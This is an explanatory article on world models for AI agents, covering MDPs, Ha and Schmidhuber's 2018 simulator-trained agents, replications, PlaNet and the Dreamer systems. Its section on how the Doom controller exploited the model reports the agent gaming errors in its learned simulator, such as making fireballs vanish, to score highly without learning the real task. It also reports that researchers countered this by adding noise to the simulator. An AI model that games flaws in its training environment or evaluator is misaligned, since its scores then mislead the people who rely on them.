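# World models for AI agents: Ha and Schmidhuber's learned simulators, LeCun's JEPA proposal and the debate over model-based reasoning

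## What a world model is and how an agent can use one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's action. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a video game or software that operates a web browser. Given the current situation and a possible action, the model predicts what would follow, and the agent can use that prediction before doing anything irreversible. The idea came to artificial intelligence from psychology and control engineering, and it is now central to a dispute over how to build capable agents.

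Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs a separate world model. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate a game, then trained an agent inside the simulation. Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 for agents that plan by predicting an abstract representation of the future rather than what it will look like. Other researchers build no separate model and expect a large network trained to act or to continue text to learn whatever it needs to know about the world. All of them use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

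### States, actions and transitions

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, divides a decision problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the environment is in some state, s. The agent takes an action, a, and the environment moves to a new state, s′, and gives the agent a reward, a single number. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so a loss now may be worth taking for a larger gain later. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s.

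The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Searching on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. Searching on a low charge leaves it low with probability β; with probability 1 − β the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Each can earns a reward of +1. Waiting never drains the battery, and recharging always fills it. These rules give the entire transition function, so a robot that estimated α and β from its own outings would have a very small world model.

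The scheme works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property. Real agents rarely receive such a state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, describes the state as a complete account of every object, position and velocity, and observations as the partial view that reaches the agent, such as the pixels of a video frame. For example, one photograph of a ball in the air shows where the ball is but not where it is going. An agent copes with this partial observability by remembering what it has observed and done. Accordingly, Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a rule that uses the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task, to assign a probability to each possible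 action.

An agent needs a transition function even to estimate the hidden state. It can assign a probability to every state the environment might be in, and researchers call this set of probabilities a belief. After each action, the agent uses P(s′ | s, a) to predict the new probabilities. When the next observation arrives, it raises the probability of the states that would have made that observation likely and lowers the others. Knowing how the environment changes therefore helps the agent estimate the current state. This is one reason people who use "world model" for a picture of the present and people who use it for a predictor of the future often misunderstand each other.

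An agent that isn't given the transition function has to learn a substitute from recorded experience. Each record contains a history, an action and the observation that followed, and training adjusts a network to give that observation high probability. The network may predict the observation directly, or an encoder may first compress the history into a latent representation, a list of numbers, and a second network then predicts the next list from the current one and the action. Ordinary video is far more plentiful than recordings labelled with actions, so many developers train on video alone. As Zhu points out, a predictor trained this way averages over whatever the people or machines in the footage did, which makes it less useful to an agent that needs to predict the effects of its own actions.

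### Features, simulation and planning

An agent can benefit from a learned world model without using its predictions. To predict the next frame, a network has to encode whatever determines that frame, and a policy can take this encoding as input instead of raw pixels. Prediction also provides a lot of training signal. Zhu observes that a robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image holds hundreds of thousands or millions of pixel values, so a network can learn more from the image in each recorded step than from the action. Fast-WAM, a robot controller that learned to predict video and actions together, generates no future frames when it acts, yet it performs competitively with systems that do. Its world model seems to have been useful mainly during training, as a source of features.

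A second possibility is to treat the model as a simulator and train a policy in it. The policy picks an action, the model returns the next latent representation or image, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. The reward comes from either another network that has learned to predict it or a separate evaluator, and the usual reinforcement learning methods then apply to the imagined experience as they would to real experience. This is attractive because a simulated robot breaks nothing and restarts at once. The finished policy can also act immediately, because it no longer needs the model's predictions. But the policy is only as good as those predictions were for the situations it reaches, and during training it tends to move away from the situations in the recorded data.

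An agent can instead use the model to plan each action as it goes. In model-predictive control, the agent considers many possible sequences of, say, ten actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and scores the results, for example by the distance between the predicted final representation and the representation of the goal. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happened and searches again. Replanning at every step lets the agent correct for prediction errors before they build up. A new goal requires only a new way of scoring, not new training, but the agent has to run a search before every action.

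Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use "planning" for any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which includes training inside a simulator. In most of the current debate, the word means only search at the moment of decision.

### A worked example: the icy path

Suppose an agent must choose each day between two paths. On the icy path it gets across with probability 0.7, for a reward of +10, and otherwise falls, for a reward of −10. The safe path always pays 6. The icy path is worth

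0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4,

so the agent should take the safe one. Then someone lays padding along the ice. The path is as slippery as before, but a fall now costs nothing:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

A model-based agent stores the probabilities and the rewards separately, so once it learns about the padding, it changes one number, repeats the sum and takes the icy path the same day. It doesn't have to fall on the padding to learn about it.

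A model-free agent may store only the value of each action, which is 4 for the icy path and 6 for the safe one. It has no record of how much of the 4 came from falls, so it can't use news about falls to correct that value and has to take more trips on the icy path instead. After each trip, a common rule moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward received. On average, the gap between the stored value and the true value of 7 then shrinks from 3 to 2.7 to 2.43 and so on, and the stored value passes 6 on the eleventh trip. But an agent that always takes the path with the higher stored value will never try the icy path, so its stored value will stay at 4.

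Drummond and Niv (2024), in their primer *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, give the same account of a blocked road. A traveller with a mental map replans on hearing of the obstruction, while one who relies on stored values has to encounter it first. They relate this difference to experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and researchers then made the food unappealing, for instance by giving the rats a drug that made them ill after eating it. The lever produced no food in the test that followed, so the rats could use only what they already knew. Rats with moderate training pressed much less, but those with extensive training kept pressing. Apparently, one animal can use both ways of choosing, and practice shifts control from the model-based one to the model-free one.

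This doesn't make the model-based agent better in general. If it had estimated the chance of crossing the ice at 0.55 instead of 0.7, its new sum would be 5.5 and it would wrongly stay on the safe path. The recalculation gives the right answer only if the estimate is above 0.6. Longer plans compound such errors, and the number of possible plans grows with each step. Drummond and Niv suggest that this explains an odd result from another experiment, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested after they had eaten their fill, the rats kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain, as though they could foresee that the food would be worthless to them from one step away but not from two.

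### From Craik to Dyna

Histories of world models usually start with the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) divided reasoning into three steps: translating external events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the results back into events. This kind of reasoning lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building bridges and driving trains over them. Craik proposed that an organism with a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Because the model includes the organism's own actions, it does more than forecast events. Craik also held that a model must work like the thing it represents but need not look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like a tide, but it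 combined oscillations to reproduce the height of the water. LeCun makes much the same argument against models that generate images.

Control engineers use a method called system identification, in which they record how a machine responds to its controls and fit an equation to the records. In the simplest case, the equation predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and least squares supplies the weights. Model-predictive control then uses the fitted equation to search over action sequences, as described above. Neural networks later made it possible to learn such a model when no one could write down the form of the equations or identify the state variables.

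Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described an agent made of two recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself and so serves as a memory. The controller chose actions, and the model network learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward. Unlike the environment itself, the model was a network, so one could calculate how a small change in any of the controller's weights would alter the predicted pain, and then change the weights to reduce it.

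The experiments were modest. With a learned model, 20 of 30 runs solved a small memory task within a million time steps. The harder task was to balance a pole on a cart without information about its speed. Attempts lasted about 25 steps on average before learning, and some lasted more than 1,000 within a few hundred trials. However, the best balancing results used equations of the cart and pole that the experimenters supplied in place of the learned network. Schmidhuber warned that when both networks learn at once, the model might forget one part of the environment while learning another. The two might also deadlock, with the controller repeating the action that looks best according to a faulty model, so that the model never receives the data that would correct it. One proposed remedy was a curiosity reward, given whenever the model's predictions failed.

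Others were working on similar ideas. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) describes a system in which one network proposes a plan. Before the agent acts, the system improves the plan by running gradient descent through a chain of learned world models, one per step. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, which alternates between learning from the world and learning from a learned model of it. A Dyna agent on the icy path would store the values 4 and 6 like any model-free agent. Once its model included the padding, it could rehearse the icy path in imagination and apply the same small corrections, so those eleven trips would take some computation but no walking. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) stresses that the agent does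 no planning between perceiving and acting, and that the learned models are often wrong. Much of the later work on training agents in imagination uses this arrangement with far larger networks.

### A contested term

The researchers of 1990 used "world model" to mean a model that took an action and returned its consequence. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) traces how researchers extended the term to video generators and, once those generators could respond to actions, began using them as substitute environments. The paper counts at least six kinds of research object that now share the name. Zhu's introduction of October 2026, a good guide to the usages, lists dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions jointly, and adds that one can regard even a policy as containing a model of the world.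 According to a Chinese-language account of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the phrase has come to stand for everything today's AI lacks.

Confusion over the term makes world models harder to evaluate. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may grade a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether an agent does better with it. A model can pass one test and fail the other. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot in which the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when one tries to drive between them. The confusion also makes it harder to compare agents that use world models with agents that have no explicit model. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) finds that no single usage of the term picks out systems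 that respond to actions, run in a loop with an environment and can readily be compared with a directly trained robot policy under one protocol.

Researchers disagree about how to define and classify world models. World Labs sorts systems by output into renderers, which produce images, simulators, which produce states, and planners, which produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that this scheme leaves out the internal model, which might serve all three. The team distinguishes between world models meant to understand the present situation, for which prediction is mainly a way to train them, and those meant to simulate future states. It puts understanding first, yet would reserve the term for systems that represent a state, model how it changes and make testable predictions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise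 excludes systems that merely generate plausible video. The survey *World Models* (2026) would divide the term into "predictive world models", which take actions into account and support decisions, and "generative world simulators", which need not do either.

The debate is partly about what "world model" means, and the definition determines how much there is to argue about. If any useful encoding of the present counts, nearly every competent agent has a world model and nobody needs to argue for building one. Many capable agents clearly lack one if the term covers only lifelike simulators.

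Here a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment's state will change, usually given an agent's action. The can-collecting robot's estimates of α and β qualify, as does Genie 3, a Google system that generates a scene frame by frame in response to a user's commands. Marble, from World Labs, does not qualify because it produces a three-dimensional scene with solid surfaces but leaves the motion to a physics engine. A network that encodes only the positions of pieces on a board does not qualify either. A generator that turns a written prompt into a video is a marginal case, since it predicts change but gives an agent no way to predict the effects of its own actions.

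An explicit world model is a separate, trained component that predicts what would follow from an action. An implicit world model is information about how the environment works that a network has encoded while training for something else, such as choosing actions or predicting text. Researchers can't run an implicit model separately, so they have to infer its existence from the network's internal activity or behaviour.

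## Ha and Schmidhuber's case: learn a simulator and train the agent inside it

A reward carries little information about what an agent did well. A driving agent may make a thousand steering decisions before it learns its total score, and the total doesn't show which of them raised it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as a network has more weights to adjust. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber noted that model-free agents were usually small for this reason, with between a thousand and a million weights. A network that learns by prediction gets far more signal from each step and can be much larger. They therefore split the agent into a large world model, which learns without rewards what a game looks like and how it changes, and a tiny controller, which learns from rewards how to act on the model's output.

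Ha and Schmidhuber tried this in a car-racing game. Then, in a game based on Doom, they trained the controller entirely inside the world model before letting it play the real game.

### Vision, memory and controller

The vision network, V, is a variational autoencoder. It compresses a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel (12,288 numbers in all), into a latent vector z of 32 numbers. Its encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each of the 32 numbers, and V draws z at random from those curves. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the frame from z. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt frames, plus a penalty that grows as the bell curves depart from a standard one. The penalty limits how much detail z can hold. It also makes V more robust to slightly unrealistic vectors, which is useful when another network produces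 them.

That other network is M, the memory. M is a recurrent network whose hidden state h, a list of 256 numbers in the racing game, summarises what has happened so far. At each step it takes the current z and the action a and outputs a probability distribution for the next z:

P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t).

This is a learned transition function in which h represents the history. For each number in z, M outputs five bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. M uses a mixture because some events either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. A mixture can put one curve on each outcome, while a single curve would be centred halfway between them, at a frame that never occurs.

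The controller, C, is a single linear formula:

a = W[z h] + b.

In the racing game, the controller computes three outputs, for steering, acceleration and braking, from weighted sums of 288 inputs (32 from z and 256 from h). It also adds a constant to each output, so it has 288 × 3 + 3 = 867 parameters.

| Network | Parameters, car racing | Parameters, Doom |
|---|---|---|
| V | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
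| M | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| C | 867 | 1,088 |

Training runs in a fixed order:

1. An agent that acts at random plays 10,000 episodes, and the program records every frame and action.
2. V learns to compress and rebuild the recorded frames.
3. V converts the recordings into sequences of z, and M learns to predict each z from what came before it.
4. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES searches for the values of W and b that earn the most reward.

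CMA-ES treats the controller's 867 parameters as a single point and maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over such points. In each generation it draws 64 candidate controllers from the distribution, runs each for 16 episodes, and ranks them by average score. It then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates and widens it in the directions that improved the score. The method needs only each episode's total score, so it does not have to work out which actions produced that score. But it has to track how every parameter varies with every other. This is practical for a few thousand parameters but not for the five million in V and M, so using CMA-ES depends on keeping the controller small.

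V processes each frame without access to h. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) therefore classifies the design as having a memoryless encoder. The controller can get information that a single frame doesn't show, such as the car's speed, only through M.

### Car racing: a model used for its features

The racing game generates a new track for every episode. A car earns an equal share of 1,000 points for each tile it visits and loses 0.1 points for each frame, so visiting every tile in 900 frames scores 910. The task counts as solved when an agent averages 900 over 100 tracks, which leaves little room for mistakes.

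Ha and Schmidhuber first gave the controller only z. It wobbled along the road, missed the sharper corners and scored 632 ± 251 (the figures after ± are standard deviations across trials). Adding a hidden layer of 40 units raised the score to 788 ± 141. Given both z and h, the linear controller without the hidden layer scored 906 ± 21, the first reported solution to the task. Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents in their comparison had scored between 343 and 652, and the best entry on the public leaderboard had scored 838. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain from M, because the controller with the hidden layer had 1,443 parameters and the linear controller with z and h had 867.

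M ran alongside the game, and this agent's controller read M's hidden state as an additional set of features. The agent never planned, because it didn't use M to predict what would follow from turning left or to compare imagined futures. Ha and Schmidhuber likened this to a baseball player hitting a fast ball without consciously working out its path. Ha's guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), calls the arrangement "model predictive control", but it involves no search over action sequences.

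The controller also learned in the real game, and even with the world model it needed a great deal of play. Each generation tested 64 candidates over 16 episodes each, for a total of 1,024 episodes, and the published agent took 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million episodes. The 10,000 random episodes used to train V and M were less than one per cent of that. According to Ha's guide, the controller reaches a score of roughly 880 after 150 to 200 generations, or about three days of computing, but getting past 900 can take weeks.

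### Doom: a model used as the game

In the Doom task, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages 750 points.

To replace the game, M also had to predict the probability that the agent dies in the next frame, and the simulated episode ends when this probability exceeds one half. At each step, M receives the agent's action, draws the next z from its mixture, and determines whether the agent is still alive. V isn't needed during this training because the controller works on latent vectors rather than images. Ha and Schmidhuber call the result a dream. Its decoded frames look like a blurry Doom, with walls that stop the player and fireballs that stay on course, although the number of monsters isn't reliable.

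The best controller trained in the dream averaged 918 steps there. In the real game it averaged 1,092 ± 556, well above the required 750 and the leaderboard's 820. Here the model did reduce the amount of real play needed. The real game supplied 10,000 episodes of random play, and the controller did all its training inside M. According to Ha's guide, the whole experiment takes less than a day on rented machines, with decent results after about 200 generations.

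Ha and Schmidhuber never trained the same controller in the real Doom game, so their result shows that training inside the model can work, but not whether it works better or worse than training in the real game. The score of 1,092 also comes from the best of several versions of the dream, which differed in a setting called the temperature, and they could tell which version was best only by testing in the real game.

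### How the controller exploited the model

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in Doom itself. M had learned from random play and was only approximately right, and optimizing the controller for high scores had favoured movements that benefited from M's errors.

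In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the shorter conference version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give one reason the controller could easily exploit flaws in M. The controller receives M's hidden state as input, and in the Doom experiment it receives all of M's internal memory. It can therefore learn which movements disturb that memory, like a player who can read the game engine's variables while playing. A policy found this way tends to fail in the real game because it depends on situations that were rare or absent in M's training data.

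Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The temperature, τ, controls how randomly the next frame is sampled from M's predictions. Raising it widens the bell curves and evens out their weights, while lowering it narrows the curves and favours the most likely one. Suppose M gives a weight of 0.9 to the monster not firing and 0.1 to it firing. Sampling raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the two so that they sum to one. The monster then fires in 10 per cent of draws at τ = 1, about 13 per cent at 1.15, about 1 per cent at 0.5, and roughly one draw in 3.5 billion at 0.1.

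Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent nearly always survived to the end of the simulated episode, but it did no better in the real game than an agent pressing buttons at random. At 1.15, it scored less than half as much in the simulation but more than five times as much in the real game. Choosing among the five controllers by their simulated scores alone would have selected the one that did worst in the real game.

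The low-temperature rows show a slightly different failure from the vanishing fireballs. At 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller had no trick to discover and no reason to learn to dodge. The row for 1.00 is better evidence that the controller benefited from the model's errors while still facing danger. The agent learned something useful at that temperature, but its score fell from 1,145 in the model to 868 outside it.

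Raising the temperature makes M harder to exploit without making it more accurate. A trick that needs a precise response from the model stops working when the response varies. The agent must also cope with fireballs that move more erratically than real ones, so the real game then seems easy. With too much noise the agent can't learn anything, and at 1.30 the average score dropped, though the results also became more consistent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups the episode with cases in which agents exploited bugs in hand-written simulators, such as hide-and-seek players that learned to surf on boxes. Programmers can often patch such bugs, but a learned model may be wrong wherever it had little training data, and nobody knows where all those places are.

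### Was the trained model necessary?

In a 2018 reproduction of *World Models*, Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Diviyan Kalainathan tested whether predicting the future helps an agent drive, as the racing result had seemed to show. Their agent scored 860 ± 120 with a trained M and 870 ± 120 with an M that kept its random initial weights.

An untrained M can't predict anything, but it is still a recurrent network, so its hidden state depends on the last several z vectors. A linear controller can extract the car's speed from that state. This suggests, as Tallec and colleagues also argue, that the jump from 632 to 906 came largely from giving the controller a memory, and that training M to predict added little. The test isn't quite conclusive. Their trained version fell short of the original 906, which they attributed to a smaller computing budget, and their M had learned the easy part of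 the game's dynamics but mostly missed long-term effects. A better M might account for the last forty points.

Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, left the vision network untrained as well. They passed each frame through fixed random layers, used CMA-ES to train only a linear controller on the output, and scored 902 ± 21 in car racing. With a new controller trained in the real Doom game, the same random layers scored 922 ± 450, below 1,092 but well above the threshold. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, also froze V and M at random values and evolved only the controller, but their agent failed to learn to drive. Chang and Futagami used vision layers that produced 512 features instead of 32 and carefully set the scale of the random recurrent weights, which may explain the difference.

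In their main experiment, Risi and Stanley challenged the premise that rewards can train only small networks. They kept the architecture of V, M and C but trained all three together with a simple genetic algorithm, which adds random noise to the weights of good agents and keeps the offspring that score well. They did not reward V for rebuilding frames or M for predicting them. After 1,200 generations of 200 agents, the best scored 903 ± 72, so total scores alone were enough to find good values for the more than 1.1 million weights in the encoder, M and C. The method needed no recordings of random play. It also used far fewer episodes than the original controller, because it ran one episode per candidate and repeated tests only for the leaders.

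The evolved networks learned to do some of what Ha and Schmidhuber trained theirs to do. V gave similar codes to scenes that called for similar steering, and M's activity changed most near corners, where anticipation matters. Doom was harder to solve this way. A change to V or M alters the controller's inputs, so even an improvement can make the agent perform worse until the controller adapts. Risi and Stanley's follow-up, *Deep Innovation Protection* (2020), temporarily shielded agents with such changes from competition. This made no noticeable difference in car racing (905 ± 80 against 903 ± 72), but it was necessary for solving the Doom task.

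Ha later helped build an agent without a world model. The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) divided each frame into 529 overlapping patches, used a small attention network to select the ten most important, and passed only their positions to a controller with its own memory. It had 3,667 parameters in total and scored 914 ± 15 in car racing and 1,125 ± 589 in Doom.

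They also tested the released *World Models* agents after changing scenery that had no bearing on the task. In the unmodified games the agents scored 901 in racing and 959 in Doom, close to the published results. Black bars at the sides of the screen cut the racing score to 166. In Doom, higher walls, a new floor texture or a patch of text near the top of the screen cut the score to between 218 and 243, about the same as random play. Tang and colleagues attribute these drops to V, which learned to rebuild whole images. As a result, z describes walls and floors as well as fireballs, and a change to the walls corrupts the controller's inputs. Agents trained entirely on rewards also lost points in the modified racing games, but they coped much better with the bars. The *World Models* agent did better than these agents only when the colours were varied, scoring 655.

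Ha and Schmidhuber had anticipated this weakness. Their V reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls but failed to reproduce tiles on the racing track that the car needed to see. A network trained without rewards has no signal for which details matter. The problem follows from the original division of labour, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it also affects M, which learns to forecast without regard to what the controller is rewarded for. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training V together with an M that also predicts rewards, though V might then not transfer to new tasks.

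These replications weaken the racing experiment as evidence for world models, because memory and adequate visual features were enough to solve it. They don't undermine the central Doom result. An untrained M can supply memory but can't replace the game, and none of the alternative agents learned to dodge fireballs without playing Doom. Their scores do show that the task didn't require a simulator, although the simulator let an agent practise without the game.

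### A loop for harder worlds

Random play was enough to train M because an agent encounters most of what either game contains within seconds. In a game with locked doors, an agent pressing random buttons would never record what lies behind them, so M couldn't simulate it. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the procedure for such cases. M and C start with random weights. The agent plays in the real environment and stores its actions and observations, M trains on these recordings, and C trains inside M. If the task remains unsolved, the agent plays in the real environment again using the improved C, reaches places it couldn't reach before, and records new data for M.

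In this version M would also predict the reward and the agent's own next action. By predicting the action, M would absorb skills the controller had already acquired, such as walking, leaving the small controller to learn how to use them. To encourage exploration, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested reviving Schmidhuber's 1990 curiosity reward. The loop should also help prevent the controller from exploiting M's errors. If the controller had come to rely on fireballs vanishing, it would face fireballs that didn't vanish the next time it ran in the real environment, and the recordings would correct M in the situations where it had been wrong.

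Ha and Schmidhuber ran this loop only once, which was enough for their two games, and left further iterations to future work. They also worried that a recurrent network of M's size would forget old parts of a large world as it learned new ones. The later systems PlaNet and Dreamer collected new data as the agent improved and trained the vision and memory networks jointly.

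## The Dreamer and MuZero systems: what a model for control must predict

A world model can't predict everything, so its designers must decide what it may ignore. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 vision network, which learned without rewards, kept irrelevant details and lost some that mattered. Dreamer and MuZero later dealt with this problem in opposite ways. In the Dreamer line, Danijar Hafner and several groups of colleagues still trained the model to rebuild images, but they also trained it to predict rewards, and the agent collected new data as it improved. MuZero, from the company DeepMind, predicts only the quantities that a search over possible moves will use, and not images.

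### PlaNet: a memory and a random state

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies, such as a walker or a cart with a pole, from camera images. PlaNet begins with a few episodes of random actions, then alternates between training its model and using the model to collect another episode. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed a similar loop for harder worlds.

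PlaNet's recurrent state-space model describes each moment with two lists of numbers. The first, h, is a deterministic memory, which a recurrent network updates from the previous state and action. The second, s, is random. The model predicts a distribution for s from the memory alone, and an encoder infers another distribution for it once the new image, o, has arrived:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

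predicted: s_t ~ p(s_t | h_t)

inferred: s_t ~ q(s_t | h_t, o_t)

When the agent imagines the future there are no images to encode, so it draws s from the predicted distribution.

Hafner and colleagues found that planning needed both the deterministic and the random parts of the model's state. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across more than a few steps, because it samples its whole state anew at each step. It could in principle learn to set the randomness of some numbers in the state to zero, but training may not find that solution.

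All the networks train together on a loss with three terms. The first is the error in rebuilding the image from h and s, and the second is the error in predicting the reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred and predicted distributions, which measures how far the prediction was from what the model inferred after seeing the image. Suppose a ball rolls behind a post and comes out on the right. If the model had given that outcome a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. It would be 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for 0.1. This term trains the model to predict, and it also discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details. On its own, an encoder could minimize this term by storing nothing, since an empty state is perfectly predictable, but the image and reward terms prevent that.

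PlaNet has no policy network and chooses actions by model-predictive control. At each step it draws many action sequences from a set of normal distributions, predicts the latent states and rewards that each sequence would produce, and adds up the rewards. It then refits the distributions to the best sequences and draws again. After several rounds it takes the first action of the average sequence. The search never decodes an image, which makes it fast enough to compare thousands of sequences per step. PlaNet performed nearly as well as strong model-free agents, and sometimes better, with about 200 times less interaction on average.

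### Dreamer: learning from short imagined rollouts

PlaNet has to repeat its search at every step, and it ignores any reward that lies beyond the end of the sequences it imagines. The first Dreamer agent, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, described, kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the search with two small networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given latent state. Training repeats these steps:

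1. The world model trains on recorded sequences and infers the latent state at each moment in them.
2. From each of those states, the actor plays a short rollout inside the model, which predicts the rewards.
3. The critic learns to predict the total reward from each imagined state.
4. The actor changes so as to raise those totals.
5. The actor plays in the real environment and adds the results to the recordings.

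In the fourth step, the first Dreamer calculated how a small change in each action would alter the later states and rewards, and adjusted the actor accordingly. Schmidhuber's 1990 system had trained its controller in the same way. This method gave the actor far more guidance than the 2018 controller got from a single score per episode.

The critic is necessary because the rollouts are short. Suppose rollouts last 15 steps and the only reward, worth 1, lies 40 steps ahead. Every rollout from the present state then earns nothing, whatever the actor does, so the actor has no reason to move towards the reward. Dreamer instead estimates the return from a state as

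r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^{14}r_15 + γ^{15}v(s_15),

where v is the critic's estimate for the last imagined state and γ is a discount slightly below one. The critic first learns from rollouts that start close enough to reach the reward. Rollouts that start further back then end in states the critic already values, so the estimate spreads backwards. With a discount of 0.997, the final state of this rollout is worth 0.997^{25}, or about 0.93, and the present state about 0.89. In practice, Dreamer averages several such estimates, which hand over to the critic after one step, two steps and so on. An agent without a critic could imagine longer rollouts, but it would then have to rely on predictions that get worse with every step.

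In tests on 20 control tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the critic made results much less sensitive to rollout length. Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The best model-free agent reached 786 after 100 million steps.

The same paper argued that predicting rewards alone should be enough given a large and varied set of recordings, but that an agent with limited data and rare rewards would probably learn a better model by also reconstructing images.

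### DreamerV3: one configuration for many tasks

The first Dreamer handled only continuous actions, such as the force at a joint. DreamerV2 surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the third version, an attempt to end the retuning that reinforcement learning usually needs for each new kind of task.

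Much of the difficulty is a matter of scale. One game pays single points and another pays thousands, and a network that suits the first may become unstable on the second. DreamerV3 therefore predicts compressed versions of large quantities, using the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It also scales down large returns before they reach the actor, but leaves small ones alone so as not to amplify noise.

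DreamerV3 also fixes a problem with the divergence term, which a model can reduce either by predicting better or by encoding only what is easy to predict. DreamerV3 weights better prediction ten times as heavily as easier encoding, and it ignores the term whenever the divergence is below a small threshold. This lets the encoder keep details that matter in a game where a few pixels decide the outcome, without a separate setting for visually complicated worlds.

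With these settings fixed, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks in eight benchmarks, each on a single graphics processor. Although the settings were shared, each task had its own world model, actor and critic, trained from scratch. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, a preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), includes results on 30 three-dimensional mazes and puzzles. DreamerV3 averaged 71 per cent of human performance on them after 100 million steps, while an earlier agent, IMPALA, reached 66 per cent after a billion.

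The best-known task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which generates a new random world for each game. The player must first obtain eleven other items, from logs to an iron pickaxe, and the agent earned one point the first time it obtained each. An expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, according to Scientific American (2025). Earlier agents had needed human recordings or a specially designed sequence of lessons. DreamerV3 used neither, and in each of its ten training runs it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. Three model-free agents never found any.

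At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a Minecraft diamond in only 0.4 per cent of 30-minute episodes. Its controls were also easier than a human player's, because it could craft an item with a single command and didn't have to hold down a key to break a block.

Hafner and colleagues tested what a model should learn by training two versions of the agent on 14 tasks, one in which image reconstruction could not shape the latent state and another in which rewards and values could not. Performance fell far more without reconstruction. Although reconstructing images can waste capacity, here it supplied most of what the agent needed to know. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) found further gains by giving its agent, Simulus, an extra reward for exploring and training it more often on the most useful recordings. The paper reported that Simulus achieved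 the best results for a given amount of experience among world-model agents that do not plan.

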